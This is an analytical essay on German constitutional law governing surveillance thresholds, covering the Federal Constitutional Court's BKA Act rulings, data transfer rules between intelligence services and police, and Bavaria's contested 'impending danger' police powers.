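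Suppose a foreign intelligence service warns of an attack on a German railway station during the summer. The warning contains no names, but the police know of an online forum whose 4,000 members praise earlier attacks, and they want to tap all the members' telephones. They have a type of event and a period, but nothing connects any particular member with the plan. Tapping every member's telephone would mostly affect people uninvolved in the plan, so the event route does not permit it. The police could still guard the stations. If the warning were firm enough to establish a concrete danger, they could also consider profiling, which does not require known suspects.

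The conduct route would cover, for example, a young man with no criminal record who sends a terrorist group abroad a video in which he swears loyalty and says goodbye to his parents. He asks the group what kind of attack he should carry out, and he has given notice on his flat for the end of the month. The police don't know the target, method or date. But his own actions make it specifically probable that he will commit some terrorist crime before long, so a statute may allow the police to tap his telephone.

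A hypothetical student has read several terrorist manifestos and stopped seeing his old friends. He has booked a flight to a region where an armed group runs training camps and where his grandparents live. These facts fit a student who is writing a dissertation and visiting family about as well as one who is travelling to a camp, so his conduct would not justify surveillance. If the police later learned that he had trained at a camp, his return to Germany would resemble the Court's own example.

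In paragraph 113, the Bundesverfassungsgericht rejects vague or "diffuse" indications because a single observation can often mean very different things, and the events may remain harmless or may lead to a danger. The judges give the example of a person about whom the police know only that he or she feels drawn to a fundamentalist understanding of religion.

The Court's example of the training camp is not entirely clear-cut, because attending a camp is alarming mainly in light of general experience with people who have attended one, and general experience alone is not supposed to be enough. The difference between the returning traveller and the students in the 2001 profile must lie in the kind of fact involved. The traveller chose to go to a camp whose purpose is violence, whereas the students matched the profile because of their age, religion and origin. The Court also said only that the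 threshold might be met in such a case, so the police would still have to look at the circumstances of the particular traveller.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht also held that the police may not put someone under deep surveillance merely because that person is in contact with a suspect and might provide leads. They need further indications that the contact is connected to the danger. The BKA Act met this condition by limiting such surveillance to contacts who knew of the preparations, could profit from the crime, or could be used by the suspect to commit it. If the police know only that the contact exists, they may use less intrusive methods to find out whether there are grounds for deep surveillance.

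### What the Court upheld and what it rejected

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted all the BKA's covert powers in principle but objected to their details. According to the Court's English summary of the judgment, *BVerfGE 141, 220* (2016), the defects did not affect the core of the powers, so it declared only two provisions void and the other defective ones merely incompatible with the Basic Law.

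| Provision | What the Court accepted | What it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| § 20g: observation, recording outside homes, informants | Use against a concrete danger | Crime prevention on too weak a forecast; too few prior court orders; no protection for the core of private life |
| § 20h: microphones and cameras in homes | Use in an acute danger against those responsible | Surveillance aimed at a suspect's contacts (void); incomplete independent screening of recordings |
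| § 20j: profiling | The threshold of concrete danger and the court order | Only the lack of general safeguards |
| § 20k: computer searches | The threshold, on a narrow reading | Screening for intimate content mainly by the BKA's own staff |
| § 20l: telephone tapping | Use in an acute danger against those responsible | Tapping people thought to be preparing a crime, without further limits; no duty to give reasons in the court order |
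| § 20m: traffic data | The rest of the provision | The same defects as in § 20l |
| § 20u: professional secrecy | Most of the provision | Stronger protection for defence lawyers than for other lawyers |
| § 20v: use, transfer and deletion of data | The BKA's further use of most data against terrorism | Overly broad transfers within Germany; keeping data for possible later use against crime (void) |
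| § 14: transfers abroad | Checks on how the receiving country treats data and people | Overly broad purposes |

All the surveillance powers also lacked general safeguards, including regular outside audits, full records, and reports to parliament and the public. The Bundesverfassungsgericht therefore listed even § 20j as incompatible with the constitution, although it accepted that provision's threshold. § 20j stated that a danger normally exists when specific preparations justify the assumption that somebody will commit a terrorist offence. The Court accepted this as an illustration but added that its 2006 requirements for profiling still applied.

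§ 20g and § 20k both allowed surveillance before a concrete danger existed, but the Court upheld only the threshold in § 20k. § 20g failed because it let officers base a forecast on general experience alone. It did not require them to establish either a type of event within a foreseeable period or individual conduct that made a terrorist crime specifically probable. § 20k did not spell out these conditions either, but its wording was so close to the 2008 decision that the Court assumed the legislature had wanted to follow its case law. The Court therefore read both conditions into § 20k as alternatives.

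During the transition period, the defective provisions still applied, but the BKA needed a court order for long-term observation, for listening to private conversations outside homes, and for using informants or undercover officers. In an emergency, it could act before getting one. It could observe people, tap telephones or collect traffic data to prevent crimes only if the case met the threshold of § 20k as the Court had interpreted it. The legislature replaced the Act in 2017. Thiel (2024), in *Verfassungsrechtlicher Feinschliff für das Bundeskriminalamt der Zukunft*, writes that the judgment and new European data protection rules prompted the reform.

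### What happens to the information afterwards

The Federal Constitutional Court made an identifiable danger a condition for collecting data, but it was less strict about later use. If the BKA has lawfully tapped a telephone to prevent a terrorist attack, it may use what it hears as a lead in another terrorism investigation, even if no new danger has yet taken shape. The Court requires only that the same authority use the data for the same task and to protect the same interests. It reasoned that investigators cannot understand terrorist networks if they treat each piece of information in isolation.

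Stricter rules apply if the data are to be used for a different purpose, for example by another authority. The Court then asks whether the new purpose would justify collecting the data afresh by equally intrusive means, so the purpose must concern comparably weighty interests or comparably serious crimes. The data must also provide a specific starting point for an investigation, but the authority doesn't normally have to show an identifiable danger again. The exception is data from surveillance of homes or searches of computers, which are so intrusive that each further use of the data must meet the original danger threshold.

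### The two dissents

Two of the eight judges who decided the case, Michael Eichberger and Wilhelm Schluckebier, published dissenting opinions. Both thought the majority had asked too much of the legislature, and neither argued for keeping concrete danger as the minimum.

Eichberger agreed with most of the general standards, including those on the grounds for surveillance, but objected that the constitution does not contain such detailed instructions. The majority had derived nearly all of them from balancing burdens and benefits, where judges can easily substitute their own assessment for parliament's. He thought parliament should have the primary role in judging how serious a threat is and how it may develop. In his view, the Court should have stated the necessary level of protection and left the means open, rather than prescribing audits about every two years, reports to parliament and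 the public, and effective sanctions to protect the people affected. He also gave the intrusion less weight than the majority did, because most of the powers did not allow indiscriminate surveillance of large numbers of people. He thought someone who came under surveillance without giving cause for it could be asked to bear this as a special sacrifice for public security.

Schluckebier went further and rejected all the majority's objections to the Act. He believed that the legislature had found a tenable balance. The BKA had used the powers in only a few cases in more than seven years, and he saw no evidence of shortcomings. That record is weaker support than it seems, because people rarely learn of secret surveillance and so can seldom complain about it. He also argued that independent screening would make the surveillance of homes too cumbersome to stop an attack, and that adding more detail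 would make an overlong statute harder to understand.

His sharpest criticism concerned chance discoveries. If officers lawfully tapping a telephone hear about a planned crime that is too minor to have justified the tap, the majority's rule bars them from passing the information on to prevent it, so the state would have to stand by while somebody came to harm. He accepted this result for homes and computer searches but called it irresponsible in certain other cases. The majority replied that its test was already more flexible than the earlier case law, and that if the new purpose did not have to be of comparable weight, almost nothing would remain of the principle that the state may use data only for the purpose that justified collecting them.

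Both dissenters also thought that the Court could have saved § 20g and § 20l by interpretation, as it had saved § 20k. They had a good point, because the majority itself applied the narrow reading of § 20k to these provisions during the transition, so the reading was evidently workable. The majority's better argument was clarity, since readers could not have found either route in the wording of § 20g. But they could not have found the conduct route in § 20k either. The two provisions differed largely in how closely the drafters had followed the Court's earlier language.

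### Criticism from both sides

One day after the judgment, Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2016) asked in *Bundesverfassungsgericht kippt BKA-Gesetz* whether it was a Pyrrhic victory for civil liberties. She called it another "yes, but" decision, in which the complainants had won on many details but the Court had confirmed that the state may use all of these covert methods against terrorism.

The civil-liberties objection to the threshold itself is that the Court gave up concrete danger as the minimum for deep surveillance. Concrete danger has a long history in the courts, and the Court relied on this when it found the term clear enough in § 20g. Identifiable danger had no comparable history. A forecast about a person is also harder to disprove than a forecast about an event. If the police expect an attack on a festival and the festival passes peacefully, they have to reconsider, but someone they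 consider capable of an unspecified attack may look just as dangerous a year later.

The Court did not deal fully with this problem. The BKA Act limited each order for observation to one or two months but set no maximum number of extensions. The judges accepted this because an identifiable danger does not usually last long, and because the intrusion becomes more severe with time and may eventually be disproportionate. Their assumption about duration is plausible for the event route but much less so for the conduct route, where the police need no particular event in view. How long observation lasts under the conduct route therefore depends heavily on the judge who decides each extension.

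Still, saying that the Court abandoned the concrete danger threshold in 2016 overstates the change. The Court had already allowed surveillance below that threshold in 2008, and the BKA Act allowed more than either ruling did. For observation, telephone tapping and traffic data, the 2016 judgment made the statute's conditions stricter. Its new concession was the conduct route, which the Court limited to terrorist crimes.

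Judges Eichberger and Schluckebier made the opposite criticism from inside the Court, that it had written much of the next statute itself. Graulich saw this more favourably, writing that the Court had explained its concerns in detail so that parliament could act on them, rather than crudely dismantling the legislature's work. He noted that legal scholars had thought the provision on surveillance of contacts in their homes could be read proportionately, but he accepted the Court's decision to strike it down for the sake of clarity. He also expected that many states would have to check their own police acts for the same weaknesses, an effect that Schluckebier thought the Court had not examined properly.

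These two criticisms are connected. When a court describes the constitutional minimum in great detail, legislatures can copy its wording and may use it for measures the judges did not have in mind. The Court developed its formula for deep covert surveillance, but in 2017 Bavaria used it to create a general police power. The Court itself later accepted identifiable danger as a threshold for some requests for telecommunications subscriber data (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2020).

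## How the threshold changes with the intrusion and the authority

Since 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court has applied its danger thresholds to measures ranging from asking a telephone company for a customer's name to hiding a microphone in a home. In these rulings, more intrusive measures require a higher threshold, and some thresholds differ between the police and the intelligence services.

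### Names, numbers and internet addresses

Subscriber data are a telephone or internet company's customer records: name, address, date of birth, number and sometimes bank details. The Telecommunications Act required companies to give these data to the security authorities, which in most cases had to show only that they needed them for their work. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Subscriber data II* (2020) found this rule disproportionate, although the judges considered the intrusion only moderate because the data do not show what anyone said on the telephone and the police cannot use them to reconstruct a person's movements. Even when the intrusion is moderate, the authorities may not make purely speculative requests.

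The police therefore need a concrete danger, but a suspected danger is enough, and the customer doesn't have to be the person responsible for it. If officers find a telephone number on a threatening note, for example, they may ask whose it is, even though it could be the victim's. The threatened interest doesn't need special weight. A legislature may also allow requests when there is only an identifiable danger, but then the threatened interest must have at least considerable weight.

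The requirements are stricter for dynamic IP addresses, which internet providers assign to a customer's connection for a limited time. If the police already know that somebody used an address to read a certain website, they also learn something about the content of a communication when the provider names the customer. The provider also has to search its traffic data to identify the customer. A concrete danger is therefore sufficient only if the protected interest has increased weight, and an identifiable danger only if the interest has particular weight.

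The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that an authority may obtain access codes such as PINs only if it also meets the conditions for using them to access what they protect. Otherwise it could collect codes on weak grounds and look for a reason to use them later.

The Court also required two separate legal bases, which it compared to two doors. One statute must allow the company to hand over the data, and another must allow the authority to request them. The federal legislature had put almost no limits on handing over data because it expected the laws governing each authority to contain them. The Court rejected this reasoning because a legislature that opens a store of private data must itself decide what the state may use the data for, even if the rules for requesting them are strict.

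### Covert surveillance by the police

In December 2022 the Court applied its 2016 standards to the police act of the state of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. The act allowed long-term observation, hidden recording, informants and undercover officers if facts justified the assumption that somebody would commit a crime of considerable importance. In 2016 the Court had found very similar wording in the BKA Act unconstitutional. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Polizeiliche Befugnisse nach SOG MV* (2022) left the provision in force until the end of 2023 at the latest, but only where there was at least an identifiable danger. The danger had to threaten life, limb or liberty, the existence or security of the state, or property of major value to the public, such as essential infrastructure.

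The act also tied several powers, including telephone tapping and computer searches, to a list of terrorist crimes. The Court declared these powers void for part of the list. The difficulty is that German criminal law punishes some acts long before an attack. For example, a woman may be very likely to raise money for a terrorist group abroad, which is a crime, although nobody yet knows of an attack that the money might pay for. A legislature may use such crimes to define when the police can act, but it must then ensure that in each case there is a concrete or identifiable danger to the interest that the criminal law protects, such as human life. Otherwise parliament could lower the surveillance threshold by making earlier and earlier preparations a crime.

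The Bundesverfassungsgericht struck down a clause that let the police install microphones and cameras in homes on the same conditions as other covert measures. The Basic Law allows such surveillance of homes only when there is an acute danger. The threshold is lower when officers secretly enter a home only to install spyware on a computer. They need a judge's order and at least an identifiable danger to a very weighty interest. The act also let the police list a person so that officers who came across them during a check would report it. This milder measure also requires an identifiable danger, but only to an interest of considerable weight.

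DW's *German top court* (2023) described the case as a bellwether for similar laws in other states. By April 2023 the parliament of Rhineland-Palatinate (Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz) had published a briefing on the decision, *Handlungsbedarf bei heimlichen Überwachungsmaßnahmen in den Polizeigesetzen* (2023; "Need for action on covert surveillance measures in the police acts").

In June 2025 the Court ruled on the use of spyware to copy messages on a device before encryption or after decryption, a technique that falls between telephone tapping and a full computer search. It upheld North Rhine-Westphalia's power to use this technique to prevent terrorist crimes. But it considered the technique more intrusive than ordinary tapping, because the spyware affects the right to the integrity of information technology systems as well as the secrecy of telecommunications. In a parallel decision on criminal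 investigations, the Court barred the technique for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less.

### Analysing and keeping data the police already have

The police can also learn a great deal from data already collected. From 2015, the law on the joint counter-terrorism database allowed "extended use", in which software searches the entries for unknown links between people, groups, places and objects. The Federal Constitutional Court reviewed this power in *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), although the federal government told it that no authority had yet used the power. The Court found the intrusion considerable because the analysis can create new suspicions that the police may act on directly.

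The police may therefore use this kind of analysis only to protect particularly weighty interests, and only if there is at least an identifiable danger. For prosecutions, investigators need a suspicion based on specific facts, which is a higher standard than the initial suspicion that opens a criminal case. The provision on prosecutions did not require such a suspicion, and the Court declared it void.

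The act allowed analysis only within a "project", a defined task with a time limit, and an independent commission generally had to approve the use beforehand. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, neither safeguard could replace a threshold. A supervisor can check the authorities' compliance only with conditions that the statute contains.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023) reviewed laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police use software to link separate police databases in order to prevent serious crimes, without requiring an identifiable danger. It accepted that the police may analyse their data automatically, but held that the analysis can itself be a serious intrusion, beyond the original collection. When the intrusion is serious, the analysis must meet the same conditions as deep covert surveillance: a particularly weighty interest and at least an identifiable danger.

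The legislature can lower this threshold by limiting what the software may do. The severity of the intrusion depends on how much data goes in, whether the data cover victims, witnesses and other uninvolved people, and whether the program merely finds matches or makes its own assessments of people. Searching a few case files for one number plate is much less intrusive than ranking everybody in the files by how dangerous they seem. If clear statutory limits reduce the intrusion considerably, the police don't need an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest.

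Storing data has its own threshold. The BKA could keep basic details of people charged with a crime on a platform it shares with other police forces, in case the details proved useful later. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal Criminal Police Office Act II* (2024) required a forecast, based on facts, that the person is sufficiently likely to have a criminally relevant connection to possible crimes and that these particular data could help the police prevent or prosecute those crimes. The law must also limit how long the data are stored, because such a forecast generally becomes less convincing over the years unless something new happens.

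### The scale for the police

The table gives the constitutional minimum for each police measure. A statute may demand more.

| Measure | Protected interest required | Danger required | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data | No special weight; considerable weight if the danger is only identifiable | Concrete, or identifiable | May 2020 |
| Customer behind a dynamic IP address | Increased weight; particular weight if the danger is only identifiable | Concrete, or identifiable | May 2020 |
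| Long-term observation, informants | Particularly weighty, such as life, liberty or the security of the state | At least identifiable | April 2016, December 2022, October 2024 |
| Telephone interception | Particularly weighty | At least identifiable | April 2016 |
| Secret computer search | Exceptionally weighty | At least identifiable | April 2016, April 2022 |
| Surveillance of a home | Public safety, especially life or the safety of the general public | Acute | April 2016, April 2022 |
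| Automated analysis of police data | Particularly weighty; less if the law narrowly limits data and methods | At least identifiable; less if the law narrowly limits data and methods | February 2023 |

The required level of danger varies less between measures than one might expect. An identifiable danger can justify both following a suspect for a week and reading everything on her laptop, though the second is far more intrusive. Much of the difference lies in other safeguards, such as the strict rules on later use of data from computer searches. A lower threshold can suffice for some milder measures. The Federal Constitutional Court noted that taking a few photographs or carrying out brief, simple observation may be a less serious intrusion.

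The threshold also depends on how many people a measure affects without cause. Profiling of the kind used in the search for sleepers reveals far less about each person than a computer search, but it affects vast numbers of people who have given no cause for it. It still requires a concrete danger, as the Bundesverfassungsgericht confirmed in 2022. An identifiable danger is enough for the counter-terrorism database, perhaps because it mostly contains people whom an authority has already linked to terrorism.

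### Why an intelligence service may start earlier

In 2017 three members of organisations under surveillance by Bavaria's domestic intelligence service challenged the state's intelligence act. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Bavarian Protection of the Constitution Act* (2022) found many of the act's provisions unconstitutional, but confirmed that the service generally does not have to wait for a danger, as police law defines it, before starting surveillance.

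The main reason is that the harm of surveillance depends partly on what the state can do with the results. An intelligence officer who overhears a suspicious conversation can only report it, so listening by an officer normally intrudes less than the same listening by the police. The service also has to recognise threats to the constitutional order while they are still forming, for instance when a group organises to undermine democratic elections but plans no particular act. It could not do this if it had to wait for an identifiable danger.

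The service still needs factual grounds for suspicion before it starts watching people. These must be tangible indications of an "endeavour" (Bestrebung), meaning a politically motivated, goal-oriented activity against the free democratic order or against the existence or security of the state. The particular measure must also be necessary to investigate this endeavour.

The more intrusive the measure, the more urgent the need for it must be. Violence, incitement to hatred, secrecy, influence in society and a growing membership all make surveillance more urgent. Intrusive methods are harder to justify against a group that acts openly and lawfully, though lawful conduct does not rule them out. If long surveillance produces nothing, the need for it may fade. The Federal Constitutional Court conceded that these criteria are less precise than the thresholds for the police, so it required an independent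 body to check the more intrusive measures in advance.

This earlier starting point does not apply to every grave threat. An endeavour must have a political aim, so a factory owner's neglect of safety does not count as one, even if an explosion could kill thousands.

It also does not apply to computer searches or surveillance of homes. These reveal so much about a person that the harm occurs as soon as any authority looks, whether or not it can make arrests. Like the police, the service needs an identifiable danger for a computer search and an acute danger for surveillance of a home. Even then, it may act only if suitable police help would not arrive in time, because averting a danger is police work.

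### Passing the findings to the police

The argument for the lower threshold no longer applies once the police receive the information, because they can act on it. The Court therefore applies hypothetical re-collection (hypothetische Datenneuerhebung), its 2016 test for data used for a new purpose, and asks whether the recipient could have been allowed to collect the data itself.

For the police, this again requires an identifiable danger. The protected interest must also be particularly weighty, even if the service obtained the information by a mild measure. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to judge each item in isolation, because an intelligence service secretly gathers many small observations on weak grounds and combines them into a picture of a person. The rule is stricter than the one for data the BKA collected itself, because the BKA had to meet a police threshold to collect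 that data and the intelligence service did not.

Suppose an informant in an extremist group reports on three members to the intelligence service. One often praises political violence, another sells stolen bicycles, and the third has drawn a plan of an electricity substation and asked two friends to help him destroy it in October. The service may pass on the information about the third to the police, because the facts point to a type of event, a period and particular people, and a substation can be vital infrastructure. It may not give the police the first man's name merely because of his opinions. Selling stolen bicycles is not serious enough to justify passing on information about the second.

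The conditions vary with the recipient. Prosecutors may receive such information only for particularly serious crimes and only if specific facts support the suspicion. Another domestic intelligence service needs only sufficient indications that the information will help it investigate a specific activity or group. The same rules apply to foreign authorities, but the service sharing the information must also make sure that the other country will respect human rights and data protection standards.

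Information can move more easily from the police to an intelligence service than the other way. The Federal Constitutional Court explained in the database case that police data have already passed the stricter test, and that an intelligence service cannot use them to coerce anyone.

The Court treated every transfer of data as a new intrusion with a new purpose, because a transfer always gives another authority access to the data. Bavaria's government had argued that sharing is part of the original purpose, since modern intelligence services increasingly detect dangers early and collect information to share it.

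The rule may leave a warning with an authority that cannot act on it, while the police, who could, are unaware of it. The service can keep investigating until the facts are firm enough to share, but a plot may develop faster than the investigation.

### Watching people around the suspect

The second BKA judgment, of October 2024, dealt with contact persons, who pose no danger themselves but are close to somebody who might. When parliament rewrote the BKA Act in 2017, it adopted the Court's two routes to an identifiable danger for observing suspects and for using informants or undercover officers against them. For suspects' contacts, parliament instead referred to a section on milder ways of collecting data, which required only facts justifying the assumption that the suspect intended to commit a terrorist offence.

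Suppose the BKA had heard that a man intended to commit an attack, but the information was too vague for either route. It could not send an undercover officer to befriend him. Oddly, the wording of the act still allowed it to send one to befriend his sister, because she knew about any preparations he was making.

The Federal Constitutional Court held that the police may use intrusive covert methods against a contact only if they could lawfully use comparable methods against the main person. If the facts are too weak to justify surveillance of the main person, there is no sufficient danger to investigate, and so no reason to watch a contact such as his sister. The contact must also have an individual link to the danger, as the 2016 judgment required.

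The federal government argued that the provision could be read as referring to the stricter conditions for suspects, but the judges thought the wording too clear for that. It did not matter whether the BKA already applied the provision narrowly, because its constitutionality depends on what the statute allows, not on current practice. The act's requirement that a judge approve most of these measures did not fix the defect either, because a judge who applies too low a threshold will approve too much surveillance. The Court let the provision continue to apply, subject to conditions, until 31 July 2025 at the latest.

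Intelligence services have more freedom here as well. They may use covert methods against people who are likely to provide leads about an extremist group. But the more intrusive the method, the closer the person's connection to the group must be, and merely talking to a member is not enough. A service may directly target a person with a computer search or home surveillance only if that person is responsible for a danger. It may include someone else's computer or home only if it has factual grounds to expect the suspect to store relevant information or hold relevant conversations there, and if targeting the suspect's own computer or home would not be enough.

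## Bavaria's impending danger: what the law says

The Bavarian parliament, the Landtag, added impending danger (drohende Gefahr) to the PAG in July 2017, with effect from 1 August. People often date the category to a later police act, of May 2018, because it became famous during the mass protests in Munich against that act. The 2018 act left the definition alone and, according to the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Generalklausel des Art. 11 a Polizeiaufgabengesetz* (2025), made only an editorial change to the general clause. But it let the police use many more of their powers against an impending danger. A third act, in 2021, moved the clause into its own Article 11a and shortened the list of interests it protects.

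| | Act of July 2017 | Act of May 2018 | Act of July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 August 2017 | 25 May 2018 | 1 August 2021 |
| General clause | New Article 11(3) | Article 11(3), with an updated cross-reference | Separate Article 11a |
| Protected interests | The state; life, health and liberty; sexual self-determination; substantial property; things of special public interest | The same | The state; life, health and liberty; sexual self-determination, for more serious offences only; critical infrastructure and major cultural property |
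| Longest preventive custody | Three months, renewable | The same | One month, and two months in total |

### What Bavaria copied and what it changed

The Bavarian government's bill of April 2017, *Gesetzentwurf der Staatsregierung zur effektiveren Überwachung gefährlicher Personen* (Bayerischer Landtag, 2017), begins with the terrorist attacks of 2016, including those in Bavaria in July and on the Berlin Christmas market in December. The official aim of the new category of impending danger, as quoted in *Die Gefährdergesetze im Lichte des Vorsorgeparadigmas* (Wegner and Hunold, 2017), was "above all" to cover preparatory acts better. The government called it a moderate rounding-off of the existing law and pointed to the Federal Constitutional Court's 2016 judgment on the BKA Act.

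The present text, *Art. 11a Allgemeine Befugnisse bei drohender Gefahr*, follows that judgment closely in places. The table compares the two.

| Element | 2016 formula | Article 11a |
|---|---|---|
| Authority in view | The BKA | The Bavarian police |
| Measures | Covert surveillance | "The necessary measures" to clarify the facts and keep a danger from arising |
| Conduct route | A person's own conduct makes a terrorist crime specifically probable | A person's own conduct makes an attack "of considerable intensity or effect" specifically probable |
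| Event route | Specific facts point to a type of event and to people whom the police can target | Preparatory acts, alone or with other specific facts, point to a type of event |
| Time | A foreseeable period or future | The foreseeable future |
| Protected interest | Exceptionally important | "Significant", as listed in the article |
| Relation to concrete danger | A lower threshold that a legislature may choose | Applies only if there is no concrete danger |

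Bavaria copied both of the Court's routes, keeping the "specific probability" in the conduct route and the event that is definite at least in its type in the event route. Its event route is stricter than the original in one respect, because it requires preparatory acts, while the Court mentioned only specific facts. Most of the other changes widen the formula.

The Court had written about one federal agency with one task, but Bavaria turned the Court's wording into a general clause for every field of police work. In *Das Gesetz zur effektiveren Überwachung gefährlicher Personen*, Müller (2018), an Interior Ministry official, presents the new powers as meant "especially" for fighting terrorism and extremism, though the clause mentions neither.

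The Bavarian clause also lets the police interfere with what a suspect does, whereas the 2016 formula allows only surveillance. The PAG-Kommission's *Abschlussbericht* (2019), the report of an expert commission that reviewed the act, mentions warning talks with people the police consider dangerous and a ban on a known jihadist driving lorries or vans. Möstl's *Polizeibefugnisse bei drohender Gefahr* (2018) points out that in 2017 the federal legislature let the BKA impose residence orders, contact bans and electronic tags on the basis of a similar threshold. However, these federal powers are for terrorism, and they are separate provisions rather than a general clause.

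The third change widens the range of feared acts that qualify. The Court had limited the conduct route to terrorist crimes. Bavaria's 2017 bill originally used the phrase "acts of violence", which the Landtag replaced with "attacks" before passing it. An attack need not be terrorist, so the clause can cover a man who may kill his former wife. But the ordinary meaning of "attack" excludes grave dangers that arise from mere neglect of safety.

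Löffelmann adds that the Bavarian event route in Article 11a requires preparatory acts but does not say that the person the police act against must have had anything to do with them. The general rules on responsible persons can fill this gap.

### A small extension or a new kind of police law

Möstl, a law professor who had advised the Landtag on the 2017 bill, defended the category as a limited extension. In his view, the Court's formula covers cases in which harm is probable enough but the police cannot yet say when, where or how it will happen. It does not primarily lower the required probability of harm. Many such cases, he argued, would once have counted as concrete dangers. Bavarian law, for example, lets an authority order a muzzle for a dangerous dog without knowing whom it will bite or when. On this view, the Court had come to use a narrower idea of concrete danger than police law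 traditionally did, and Bavaria was closing the resulting gap.

He also had some sympathy for the drafters, because a legislature risks being accused of "copy and paste" if it repeats the Court's wording and suspected of departing from the case law if it writes its own rules.

Löffelmann's main objection was that Bavaria had put the formula in a general clause, which he argued makes a rule of what the Court had meant as an exception. He also thought the article uses so many indefinite terms that neither officers nor citizens can tell when it applies. The official reasons for the bill did little to clarify this. Their examples were a traveller from a terrorist training camp, killing sprees, and the planning of several murders to get at other people's property. All of these threaten life, although the 2017 list also protected substantial property.

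Möstl and Löffelmann disagreed partly because they were looking at different things. Möstl is persuasive about the definition, since a threat can be serious and probable while its details are unknown. But his argument shows only that the police should be able to act in such cases. It does not explain why their power to act should be open-ended, and Löffelmann's objection is strongest on that point.

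### The powers that depend on it

The definition matters well beyond the general clause because many special provisions of the PAG refer to it. The clause itself takes second place to them, so an officer who wants to tap a telephone must meet the conditions for tapping telephones, including a judge's order where the law requires one. The PAG-Kommission listed the powers that the police could use against an impending danger after the 2018 act. They include:

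- checking identity, taking fingerprints and photographs, and enforcing a summons
- sending people away from a place, forbidding contact with someone, and ordering people to stay in or keep out of an area or to report to the police
- searching people, their belongings and online storage that their devices can reach, and seizing objects, assets and data
- electronic tagging and the interception of post
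- undercover officers, informants and automatic number-plate readers
- telephone interception, spyware for reading messages, secret computer searches, and cutting off communications
- drones, and requests for information from the intelligence services

In its 2018 bill, which the left-wing party Die Linke reprinted in a reader on the act, the government described the extension as a consistent application of the 2016 judgment to further powers. The bill also added controls, including yearly reports to a parliamentary committee on covert data collection. The police have since gained more powers to act on impending danger. Under LexMea's *Art. 29a [Bay]PAG*, they may use force against a drone that poses such a danger if other means would be hopeless or much harder.

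Some of these provisions require more than the general definition. As the application for judicial review by Die Linke im Bundestag (2018) shows, the 2018 act allowed tagging to protect life or sexual self-determination but not substantial property, and it allowed intercepting post only to protect an even shorter list of interests.

Preventive custody still requires a concrete danger, although critics often discussed it together with impending danger. The 2017 act abolished the old 14-day limit on custody but kept this requirement. Impending danger can still lead to custody indirectly. The police can use it to order somebody to keep away from a neighbourhood, and can detain that person if there is no other way to enforce the order. They can also detain somebody who refuses to wear a tag. The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 18.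 Dezember 2024* (2024) records that opponents of the 2017 act called this detention "through the back door". The state government replied that custody does not follow automatically.

### The protests of 2018

On 21 March 2018 a Landtag committee heard experts on the second bill. Löffelmann, whom the opposition Social Democrats had asked for an opinion, called the bill a "violent paradigm shift". He told the committee that it would give Bavaria's police far wider powers to avert danger than the BKA had for fighting terrorism. He knew of no other German bill that had extended so many police powers at once.

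People demonstrated against the bill in Munich on 10 May. The Landtag passed it five days later, and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a Munich newspaper, reported that Bavaria now had the toughest police act in Germany. The state government blamed an "unprecedented disinformation campaign" and responded with an information campaign, which the head of the state police said had reached over 100,000 users on Facebook alone.

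### What the commission found

On 12 June 2018 the state cabinet decided to set up an independent commission, the PAG-Kommission. A retired president of the Bavarian Constitutional Court chaired the six-member commission, which also included a former head of the state criminal police and the state's data protection commissioner. It met 24 times and reported on 30 August 2019. It examined how the act worked in practice and left the courts to decide whether the act was constitutional.

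It could not find out how often the police had relied on impending danger, because the law did not require officers to record it and neither the Interior Ministry nor the Justice Ministry had figures. Bavaria's police chiefs said they used the category often, for instance in cases of domestic violence. They also said it had been introduced mainly for doctrinal reasons, following the 2016 judgment, and not because of any obvious problem in practice.

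Electronic tagging was an exception, because the ministry reported each case. Between August 2017 and June 2019, courts ordered 13 tags for 12 people. The police regarded only four of the 12 as dangerous Islamists, and most of the others had threatened or attacked members of their families. Every order relied on an impending danger. But in the cases without a terrorist background, the commission thought a concrete danger already existed, because the authorities knew who was at risk, what kind of crime to expect and that it might happen soon.

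It suspected that officers and judges chose impending danger because the PAG defined it at length and did not define concrete danger. Some police chiefs confirmed that they now used impending danger for measures they would previously have based on concrete danger. Such a shift makes the lower threshold the normal one, and officers may then stop asking whether the higher one is met. It does not by itself mean that the police intervened earlier than before.

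The commission found no evidence of abuse, and the protest alliance noPAG gave it no specific cases. But without records, this is weak evidence that the police used the power well.

The use of custody also drifted away from terrorism. The police recorded 17,806 preventive detentions in the first year or so after the 2017 act, hardly more than the 17,424 in the same period a year earlier. The change was in long detentions, and by June 2019 courts had ordered custody of more than 14 days for 19 people, 16 of them foreign nationals. Seven orders followed unrest at a reception centre for asylum seekers, and one allowed the police to hold a man for a month to stop him from leaving restaurants without paying. The commission recommended a much shorter maximum.

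It wanted to keep impending danger but make it narrower and easier to distinguish from concrete danger. It proposed that the PAG define concrete danger too, and that the police use the new clause only if no concrete danger existed. It proposed removing substantial property from the list of protected interests, and replacing "things" of special public interest with critical infrastructure and important cultural property. It wanted sexual self-determination to count only where serious offences threatened it, because the 2017 wording would have let the police act early even against exhibitionism.

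The Landtag adopted most of this in 2021. It limited the protection of sexual self-determination to offences with a minimum sentence of three months in prison. But it left health on the list and kept the word "significant", although the commission had found no practical need to depart from the Court's "exceptionally important".

### A threat without a time or place

In 2025 Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, explained the purpose of the clause using the example of an extremist who announces an act of violence that would kill and injure many people. The police do not know where, when or how he will carry it out. According to the Bayerisches Innenministerium's *Herrmann* (2025), this is not yet a concrete danger under the Federal Constitutional Court's requirements, but it is an impending one, so the police can investigate and eventually stop him.

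The first half of this answer is doubtful. *Art. 11 Allgemeine Befugnisse*, as amended in 2021, contains essentially the traditional definition of concrete danger and does not mention place, time or method. If the man has a weapon, has attacked people before and says he will act soon, many police lawyers would traditionally have seen a concrete danger. Article 11a would then not apply, and the police would use the ordinary general clause. The minister's answer depends on the narrower idea of concrete danger that Möstl attributes to the Court.

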